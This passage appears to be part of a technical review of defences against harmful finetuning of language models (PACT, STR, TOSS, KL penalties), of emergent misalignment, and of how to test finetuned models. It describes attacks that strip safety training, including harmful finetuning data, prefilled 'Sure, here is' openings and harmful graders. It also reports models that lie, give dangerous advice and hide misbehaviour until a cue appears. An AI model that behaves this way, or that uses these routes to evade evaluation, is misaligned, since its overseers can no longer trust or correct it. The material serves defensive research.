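PACT selects tokens by comparing a safety-trained model with its base version. The safety-trained model first answers a set of harmful questions. Both models then process these answers, and PACT calculates how much more probability, on average, the safety-trained model gives each token in the vocabulary than the base model does. It keeps the 50 tokens with the largest differences. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "or", "but" and the comma. The list differs between models, so the provider has to make a new one for each.

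To test whether the safety words matter, Wang and colleagues changed the words' raw scores while Qwen2.5-7B was answering harmful requests. Adding 5 to each safety word's score at every step lowered the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while adding 5 to the scores of 50 random words raised it to 35.0%. Banning the safety words raised it to 41.5%. The ban is the more informative test, because adding 5 multiplies a word's odds by almost 150 and may simply have filled the answers with refusal phrases. The eight-point increase under the ban means the safety words contribute to refusal, but the model can mostly refuse without them.

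The training loss is:

L = cross-entropy + 3 × KL(target, finetuned model)

PACT computes the KL divergence at every position in the response, but only over the 50 safety words. To get the target distribution, it multiplies the reference model's probability for each word by the word's weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The weight is the average difference used to select the word for the list.

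These weights make the target differ somewhat from the reference model's own behaviour. Suppose the list contained only "I", with a weight of 0.06, and "can", with a weight of 0.02, and the reference model gave them probabilities of 0.40 and 0.20. The products are 0.024 and 0.004, so the target splits 86% to 14%, whereas the reference model splits 67% to 33%. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards the most typical words of refusal even before the customer's data has any effect. This may be why some PACT models ended up safer than they started.

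If rescaling applies to both sides of the comparison, the penalty also has a weakness, because all 50 words could become ten times less likely without changing it, as long as their proportions stayed the same. In practice, the raw scores of the safety words on harmful requests did decline under PACT, but they stayed much closer to their original level than under plain finetuning.

### Reading the response without the prompt

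A reference model is less likely to refuse when its context already contains half a harmful answer, which makes it a poor guide to safe behaviour at that point. PACT therefore runs the reference model a second time without the customer's prompt and mixes the two predictions. It gives the second prediction more weight when the model in training spreads its probability over many safety words but the reference model, run without the prompt, doesn't.

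The mixture varies less than this description suggests. Its weight always falls between 27% and 73%, because it is a sigmoid of the difference between two numbers that each lie between 0 and 1. Even on harmless text, the promptless prediction makes up at least a quarter of the target near the start of the response, though its share shrinks later.

Wang and colleagues added the components one at a time to measure the effect of each. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on AGNews, a task of sorting news articles by topic, with 10% harmful examples. They then tested the model on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, and Llama Guard-3-8B judged its answers.

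| Penalty | Task accuracy | Harmful answers on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.30% | 73.00% |
| Only the 50 safety words | 88.50% | 69.00% |
| With a weight for each word | 89.20% | 51.50% |
| With the promptless prediction | 88.70% | 10.50% |
| With less of it later in the response | 89.10% | 13.50% |

Selecting 50 words, the idea in the paper's title, lowered the rate by only four points, while the promptless prediction lowered it by 41. The table has no row that combines the promptless prediction with a penalty over the whole vocabulary, so the method might work as well without any list of words. Wang and colleagues found that safety stayed fairly stable as the list grew from 50 words to 1,600, which also suggests that the exact choice isn't critical.

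PACT as a whole did well, including when compared with the position-based loss. The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K, then the share of harmful answers on HarmBench, after training on 4,500 maths problems and 500 harmful examples.

| Model | Before finetuning | Plain finetuning | Position-based loss | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.56 / 7.00 | 81.65 / 94.50 | 55.95 / 80.00 | 80.89 / 29.50 |
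| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.39 / 9.50 | 75.59 / 87.00 | 77.56 / 78.50 | 75.82 / 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42.76 / 16.00 | 46.40 / 77.00 | 43.67 / 34.50 | 44.20 / 4.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.54 / 0.00 | 75.74 / 86.00 | 78.62 / 42.50 | 79.76 / 14.50 |

PACT was the safer method on all four models and kept most of what they learned, although Qwen and Gemma remained clearly less safe than before finetuning. It reduced performance more on some other tasks. On film reviews, PACT reached 92.78% accuracy, compared with 95.87% for plain finetuning. On a clean AGNews file, where plain finetuning caused almost no loss of safety, PACT was 2.3 points less accurate and two points safer on HarmBench.

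PACT's penalty applies throughout the response, so an opening refusal doesn't defeat it as it does the position-based loss. When Wang and colleagues put a fixed refusal in front of some adversarial training data, Llama-3.1-8B's rate on HarmBench rose only from 1.5% to 5.5% with PACT, compared with 95% after plain finetuning on the same data.

### A simpler version with three words

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, do without the search for safety words. They take three common ones from typical refusals, "I", "cannot" and "can't", and penalise any change in their raw scores:

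L = cross-entropy + λ × average over positions of Σ_k (s_k,ref − s_k)²

Here s_k is the raw score that the model in training gives to safety word k, and s_k,ref is the reference model's score for the same word. The method is called safety token regularization (STR). Most of the experiments use only one or two safety words.

A token's probability can change even if its raw score stays the same. Suppose the reference model has two candidate tokens, "I" with a score of 4 and "Sure" with a score of 1, so "I" has a probability of 95%. If finetuning raises the score of "Sure" to 6, the probability of "I" drops to 12%, but the penalty is still zero because the score of "I" is still 4.

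This weakness didn't appear in the tests on PureBad. The table gives the share of answers that an automated classifier flagged as harmful. Plain finetuning here means LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Model | Before | Plain finetuning | STR with "I" | STR with "cannot" | STR with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 62.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
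| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 47.3% | 13.5% | 7.7% | 4.0% |

STR also protected against the loss of safety caused by finetuning on harmless data. After finetuning on Alpaca, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 23.7% or 31.7% of requests, depending on the number of added weights. A penalty on "I" alone lowered these rates to 2.9% and 0.0%. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were about as good as those of SaLoRA, an established method that restricts how the weights can change.

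When Bach and Tran repeated the Alpaca test with randomly chosen tokens instead of safety-related ones, the finetuned model was again safer than after plain finetuning. They suggest that preserving any information from the original model may help preserve its safety, but say the mechanism is uncertain. If they are right, STR may work partly by limiting how much finetuning changes the model overall. This would fit the finding that PACT works about equally well with 50 words or 1,600.

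A method that slows learning in general should also slow learning of the task, and the published tests hardly examine this. On Alpaca, STR raised the loss on held-out examples only from 0.79 to 0.80 or 0.81, which is reassuring. Bach and Tran also tested accuracy after finetuning on commonsense questions, where STR often did better than LoRA. But LoRA was unstable in several of those runs, and finetuning on the questions did almost no damage to safety to begin with. No experiment combined a useful task with harmful examples in one file.

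The provider also has to choose λ. Bach and Tran use larger values for risky datasets and smaller ones for harmless data, down to 0.1 for the commonsense questions. A provider that doesn't know how risky a file is would have to test several values or screen the file first, which would again require a guardrail.

### What safety words can't protect

PACT and STR train the model to imitate the whole response. In the support answer about the locked account, this would include the break-in passage as well as the good advice, though both methods try to preserve the model's readiness to refuse. With accurate token weights, STAR-DSS or TOSS would train the model only on the good advice.

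This works best when the request itself is harmful, because the reference model is then likely to refuse and the penalty can preserve that refusal. The support answer responds to an innocent question, so the reference model is unlikely to say "I cannot" at any point before the break-in passage. Keeping that phrase at its original, low probability does nothing to stop the model being finetuned from learning the passage. The tests of PACT and STR include no such case. A provider could combine a penalty on safety words with weights on the response, but neither paper does so.

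### What each method requires

The methods differ less in the length of their code than in what the provider must have ready before training.

| Method | Models besides the one in training | Harmful data | Added cost | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-DSS | Guardrail and reference model | None | One guardrail run per chunk, plus the reference model's predictions | Chunk size, λ |
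| Position-based loss | Reference model | None | 1.5 times the training time | β at each position |
| TOSS | Harmful model and useful model | About 1,300 examples with answers | Training both models and running them over the file | Share of tokens to mask |
| TOSS-Pro | As for TOSS | As few as 500 examples to start | More training and scoring in each round | Also the number of rounds and of added responses |
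| PACT | Reference model, and its base version to choose the words | Harmful questions only | 1.6 times the training time and 1.8 times the memory | Penalty strength, number of words, when to fade out the promptless prediction |
| STR | Reference model | None | 1.3 times the training time | λ, choice of words |

The times for the position-based loss and PACT come from Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, and the time for STR comes from a different setup with Llama-2. The position-based loss could take less time than measured, because it needs only one number per token from the reference model, which the provider could compute before training.

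TOSS requires the most from a provider: a stock of harmful answers, a deliberately harmful model that the provider must keep secure, and clean examples similar to the customer's task. The provider can save some work by reusing the masks. Masks made with Llama-3-8B also worked for two smaller Llama models that split text into the same tokens, with HEx-PHI win rates of 69.87% and 66.89%.

Few of these methods have been tested in the same experiment. The position-based loss preserved safety less well than STAR-DSS in Peng and colleagues' tests and less well than PACT in Wang and colleagues' tests, but each team was testing its own method against the loss. Li and colleagues compared TOSS with SEAL, with adding safe examples, and with two methods that repair a model after finetuning. Bach and Tran compared STR mainly with methods that restrict or correct a model's weights. No published experiment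 appears to compare STAR-DSS, TOSS and PACT with one another.

A provider also can't rank STAR-DSS and PACT by how far each one beat the position-based loss, because that loss's own results varied widely. Models trained with it on harmful data gave harmful answers anywhere from under 5% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the file. To compare the methods, a provider would have to run them on its own model with the same file and safety test.

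## What token scores cannot see, and how to check a finetuned model

Token-level weighting can only reduce the influence of text that its scoring method marks as risky. When a response scores near 1 throughout, STAR-DSS treats it almost exactly as plain finetuning does. This is right for most harmless text, but some files make a model unsafe even though every response in them looks acceptable. Finetuning on ordinary instructions can weaken a model's refusals, and TOSS gave little extra protection against that. A file that teaches one bad habit can also change how the model behaves on unrelated subjects.

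### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow task

Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. The answers contained security holes that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). The finetuned model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

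Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control files. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither file caused broad misbehaviour on the standard test questions. A method that scores only the response can't distinguish the second control from the harmful file, because their responses are the same. A guardrail also receives the prompt, but it would have to detect both the security hole and that the user hadn't asked for one.

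Guardrails seem poor at the first of these tasks. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on text from eight domains. Llama Guard-3-8B caught 7.5% of the unsafe items about code generation, and the three-billion-parameter Granite Guardian caught 54.6%.

Finetuning on bad advice has a similar effect to finetuning on bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misbehaviour, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to notice and filter out.

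The size of the effect varies a great deal:

- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B went from 0% to 40.7% misaligned answers after training on risky financial advice.
- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models trained on medical, financial and sports data, measured on prompts outside those subjects.
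- Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 files each. Ministral-3-14B changed the most and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed at all, with no clear relationship to model size.

The effect also may not be robust, since *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained the improvement.

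In most of these files every answer was bad, unlike in a careless customer's file. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A customer with a few wrong answers among thousands might therefore seem safe from this problem.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Diluting the bad data may only hide the effect. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, first on their own and then with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

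| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain questions | GPT-4o, with template | GPT-4.1, plain questions | GPT-4.1, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A provider that asked only the plain questions would have approved nearly all of these models. Some misbehaviour under the template remained even when insecure code made up 5% of the file.

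The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

Training on good data afterwards doesn't reliably fix this either. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a model trained on insecure code, judging by their standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues tried to realign GPT-4o with up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. It then rarely misbehaved on the plain questions, but still did so 0.41% of the time with the template, about ten times as often as without it.

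These results fit a more general pattern reported by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. The closer a test prompt was to the training file in the original model's internal representations, the worse the finetuned model behaved on it, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. A provider can measure these distances before training and use them to choose test prompts.

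More generally, training examples can be harmful only when combined, or their harmful content can be disguised, so even an accurate check can miss harmful data if it judges examples one at a time.

### Defences during training and what they cost

If the provider can't find the bad text, it can constrain the whole finetuning job. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to do this on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions. Each figure comes from one training run.

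| Training file | No defence | KL penalty | Persona vector | Selected safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.29 | 2.21 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.75 | 1.58 | 0.17 | 1.48 |
| Bad security advice | 26.25 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.26 |

The KL penalty is the one in STAR-DSS, except that it applies equally to every token whatever the text contains:

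L = cross-entropy + 0.1 × KL(finetuned model, reference model)

The KL penalty removed at least 90% of the misbehaviour on every file, but it interferes with learning when the customer's task differs sharply from what the model already does. Kaczér and colleagues built an algebra task in which the usual operators swap meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for division. Plain finetuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three tiers with swapped operators. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed between 0% and 1%, the same as before finetuning.

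This is a surprisingly complete failure for such a weak penalty. Suppose the reference model gives the right token a probability of one in a million. The two terms of the loss balance when the finetuned model gives that token a probability of about 69%, so the model can learn a single token quite well. But if an answer needs ten such tokens in a row, the model would produce it only about 2% of the time. This compounding may explain part of the failure.

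The penalty did not reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy was 44.55% with the penalty and 41.60% without it. The model may have been able to learn the task while staying near the reference because the answers come from the passage. Kaczér and colleagues do not determine how often the penalty would hurt real customers.

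A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that separates malicious answers from helpful ones. Adding it during training pushes the model towards malice, so the training changes the weights less in that direction. The provider removes the vector afterwards. This worked well against misbehaviour and did not harm performance on the swapped-operator task, but it made the model worse at learning the narrow behaviour in three of the four harmful files. A provider may welcome that when the behaviour is bad medical advice, but it shows that the method can interfere with learning from a customer's file.

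The last column uses safe examples chosen for how well they separate good models from bad ones. For each candidate, the provider computes

score = (loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / loss under the aligned model

with a small constant added to the denominator for stability. A candidate with losses of 2.4 and 0.8 scores 2.0. The provider drops refusals, which otherwise dominate the top of the ranking and make the finetuned model less coherent, and adds the best of the rest until they equal 5% of the customer's file. This method preserved learning on every task, and Kaczér and colleagues recommend it. However, 11% to 15% of the model's answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with about 2% or less under the KL penalty. It is also a form of dilution, so a provider that uses it should test the model with cues from the customer's file.

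STAR-DSS could borrow from this work by keeping a small KL penalty even on text that scores near 1. Goel and colleagues' risk-adjusted loss already does this, and at zero risk its penalty is about as strong, relative to imitation, as the one Kaczér and colleagues used. No one appears to have tested either method against emergent misalignment. A minimum penalty would also hurt results on unusual tasks, which STAR-DSS avoids by letting the penalty vanish.

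### Reinforcement finetuning

In reinforcement finetuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader instead of finished responses. The model writes its own responses during training, and the grader scores them. These responses change as the model changes, so the provider has no fixed text to score before training.

The harmful part of a reinforcement finetuning job may be the grader. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded either insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law and car maintenance. The models became broadly misaligned even though they were never shown harmful answers written by anyone else. A provider that screens only the customer's prompts would find little wrong with them.

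Scoring the answers as the model writes them is possible but takes a lot of compute. If the model writes eight 100-token answers to each prompt and the guardrail runs every five tokens, it runs 160 times per prompt in each pass, or 1,600 times over ten passes. Supervised finetuning on one 100-token response needs 20 runs in total, because the provider can reuse the scores in every pass. A streaming guardrail would reduce the compute needed to score the model's answers.

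As of October 2026, there appears to be no published method that gives token-level safety signals for user reinforcement finetuning. The closest defence, *Token Buncher* (2025), modifies the model before the customer gets access to it. The paper argues that reinforcement learning is a greater threat to safety training than supervised finetuning, because it removes refusals more effectively while barely affecting general performance. The defence trains the model to be less uncertain in its responses to harmful requests. Reinforcement learning needs varied answers to find the ones that earn a reward, so it learns little from a model that nearly always answers the same way. A second component makes the model's abilities collapse if someone trains it on harmful tasks anyway.

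The KL penalty also works in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 66.33% to 90.66% without a penalty and to 87.66% with one. The test had only 100 problems, so the three-point gap could be due to chance. Accuracy did not improve with the persona vector. It was 66.00% at a low strength and 38.33% at a higher one.

### Harmless text that the guardrail flags

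Guardrails also mistake safe text for unsafe text. If a guardrail gives sound legal or security advice a low score, STAR-DSS keeps the model's predictions on that advice close to the original ones, even though the customer paid to change them. The finished model contains no record that training skipped part of the file.

*Poly-Guard* allows a rough estimate of how common this is. Kang and colleagues pair each unsafe item with a harmless one on the same topic. They report the share of unsafe items that each guardrail catches and an F1 score, which combines that share with the share of alarms that are correct. Because there are equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, these two figures imply a false alarm rate. The table gives the results for the three-billion-parameter Granite Guardian. The last column is calculated from the published scores and is approximate because those scores may be averages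 over many categories.

| Domain | Unsafe items caught | Harmless items flagged (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 86.0% | About 4% |
| Law | 74.3% | About 11% |
| Code generation | 54.6% | About 17% |
| Cybersecurity | 90.0% | About 22% |

On these figures, a bank would lose little of its file, while a security company might lose a fifth. Other guardrails have different weaknesses. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the unsafe legal items, but its F1 score implies that it also flagged most of the harmless ones, so its flags depended more on the subject than on the harm.

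These false-alarm rates are probably higher than a typical customer would see, because Kang and colleagues made the harmless items deliberately difficult by rewriting unsafe ones. Across the benchmark, guardrails missed unsafe text more often than they raised false alarms. The benchmark has no medical domain, so a provider with hospital customers would have to measure the false-alarm rate on medical text itself, for example by running the guardrail on a few hundred responses that a clinician has approved.

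### A procedure for checking the finished model

Most of these problems show up only when the finetuned model is compared with the reference model it started from, so the provider should run every test on both, with the same prompts, settings and judge. A third model, trained on the same file by plain finetuning, helps to separate the effects of the weighting from those of the data. Training this third model is too expensive for every job but reasonable when the provider first sets up a defence.

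1. **Read a sample of score curves.** Before training, plot the scores of about 100 responses from the customer's file. People should read the passages where the score drops, to find false alarms, and some that score near 1, to find missed harm. A subject expert is better placed than a safety reviewer to notice subtly wrong advice.
2. **Test safety.** Use harmful requests such as those in HEx-PHI and AdvBench.
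3. **Test general capability.** MMLU and ARC-Challenge will show whether the model has lost knowledge. Domingues and colleagues also test whether it still follows instructions and whether its answers make sense, since multiple-choice questions can miss both.
4. **Test the customer's task.** Hold back some of the customer's examples for this. If the model writes code, scan the code for vulnerabilities as well as running it. *SoK* (2025) found that finetuning on text unrelated to code made models write more vulnerable code that still worked as well as before.
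5. **Test refusals of harmless requests.** XSTest and OKTest are sets of safe questions that contain alarming words. They have only a few hundred items, so the provider should add harmless questions from the customer's own field.
6. **Change the opening.** Start the model's answer to a harmful request with "Sure, here is", and separately with a refusal, then let it continue.
7. **Add cues from the file.** Ask ordinary open-ended questions in the customer's format, with the customer's system prompt and on the customer's topics. For the IT company with the locked-account answer, this could mean putting a general question inside a support ticket.

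The open-ended questions should cover several kinds of misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues measured eight, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user, and compared the results with those from the eight questions in the original 2025 work. After training on insecure code, their eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original questions, although discrimination had clearly increased. Among pairs of finetuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed substantially in at least one behaviour.

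A fixed list of prompts will never include every cue, so a provider could use another model to look for them. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that reads the training data, questions the original and finetuned models, and compares their answers. In one case, the finetuned model answered non-coding questions safely, but the agent found the problem by giving both models the same coding tasks.

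### How large a difference has to be

A safety score is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. If a model answers a share p of n prompts safely, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

STAR-DSS scored 72.12% on the 330 prompts of HEx-PHI, with a margin of error of 4.8 points, and 89.42% on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. Halving either margin would take four times as many prompts.

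The combined margin of error for the difference between two models on HEx-PHI is about 6.7 points. STAR-DSS leads whole-response filtering by 15.76 points, which is well outside that margin. Its 3.33-point gap with the untouched model is well within the margin, as are most of the differences between neighbouring chunk sizes.

A provider can do better by keeping every answer and comparing the two models prompt by prompt, since only the prompts on which they disagree help show which is safer. The 3.33-point gap is 11 answers. Suppose the models disagree on 41 prompts, with one safe on 26 of them and the other on 15. The difference of 11 is within the margin of error, which is 1.96 × √41, or about 12.5, so the gap could be due to chance. If they disagree on only 15 prompts, split 13 to 2, the difference is still 11 but the margin falls to about 7.6, so the gap is probably real.

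Detecting rare misbehaviour takes many more answers. A model that misbehaves 0.41% of the time, like the one that Dubiński and colleagues retrained on 10,000 good examples, would pass a test of 100 answers about two times in three. The provider would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. Those answers should come from many different prompts, because 100 answers to one question mostly show how the model responds to that question.

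These margins don't account for errors by the judge or variation between training runs. Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's harmfulness ratings with those of human annotators on 200 answers and found a correlation of only 0.60. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 adopted an unwanted persona under a particular prompt in 0% to 90% of its answers, depending on the run, though the runs differed only in their random seed. A provider should repeat the training at least three times with each setting before choosing a chunk size or a value of λ based on a difference of a few points.

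### Which fault a symptom points to

| Test result | Likely fault | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Less safe, and harmful training text scored high | The guardrail missed the harm | Score the file again with a guardrail from another family |
| Less safe, although the harmful text scored low | The KL penalty is too weak, or training was unstable | Try other values of λ and repeat the run |
| Less safe, and reviewers find nothing harmful in the file | Erosion by harmless data, or a narrow bad habit | Ask a subject expert to check the answers, and retrain with safe examples added |
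| Safe on standard prompts but not with cues from the file | The model has tied the behaviour to a context | Retrain without the examples that share the cue |
| Safe until the answer opens with "Sure, here is" | Shallow safety training, perhaps inherited | Try the same openings on the reference model |
| Weak at the task, and harmless text scored low | False alarms | Restore full weight to passages that reviewers have cleared, and retrain |
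| Weak at the task, and the text scored near 1 | The data or the training settings | Compare with plain finetuning |
| Safer, but refuses harmless requests | Too many refusals in the added safe data | Replace some with helpful answers to borderline questions |
| Safer, but weaker on capability tests | General damage to the model | Read the answers to see whether they make sense |

Several faults can occur together, and the score curves are often the quickest way to tell them apart. For example, they would show whether the loss of accuracy that Zhang and colleagues saw on film reviews came from low scores on one-word labels or from the training set-up.
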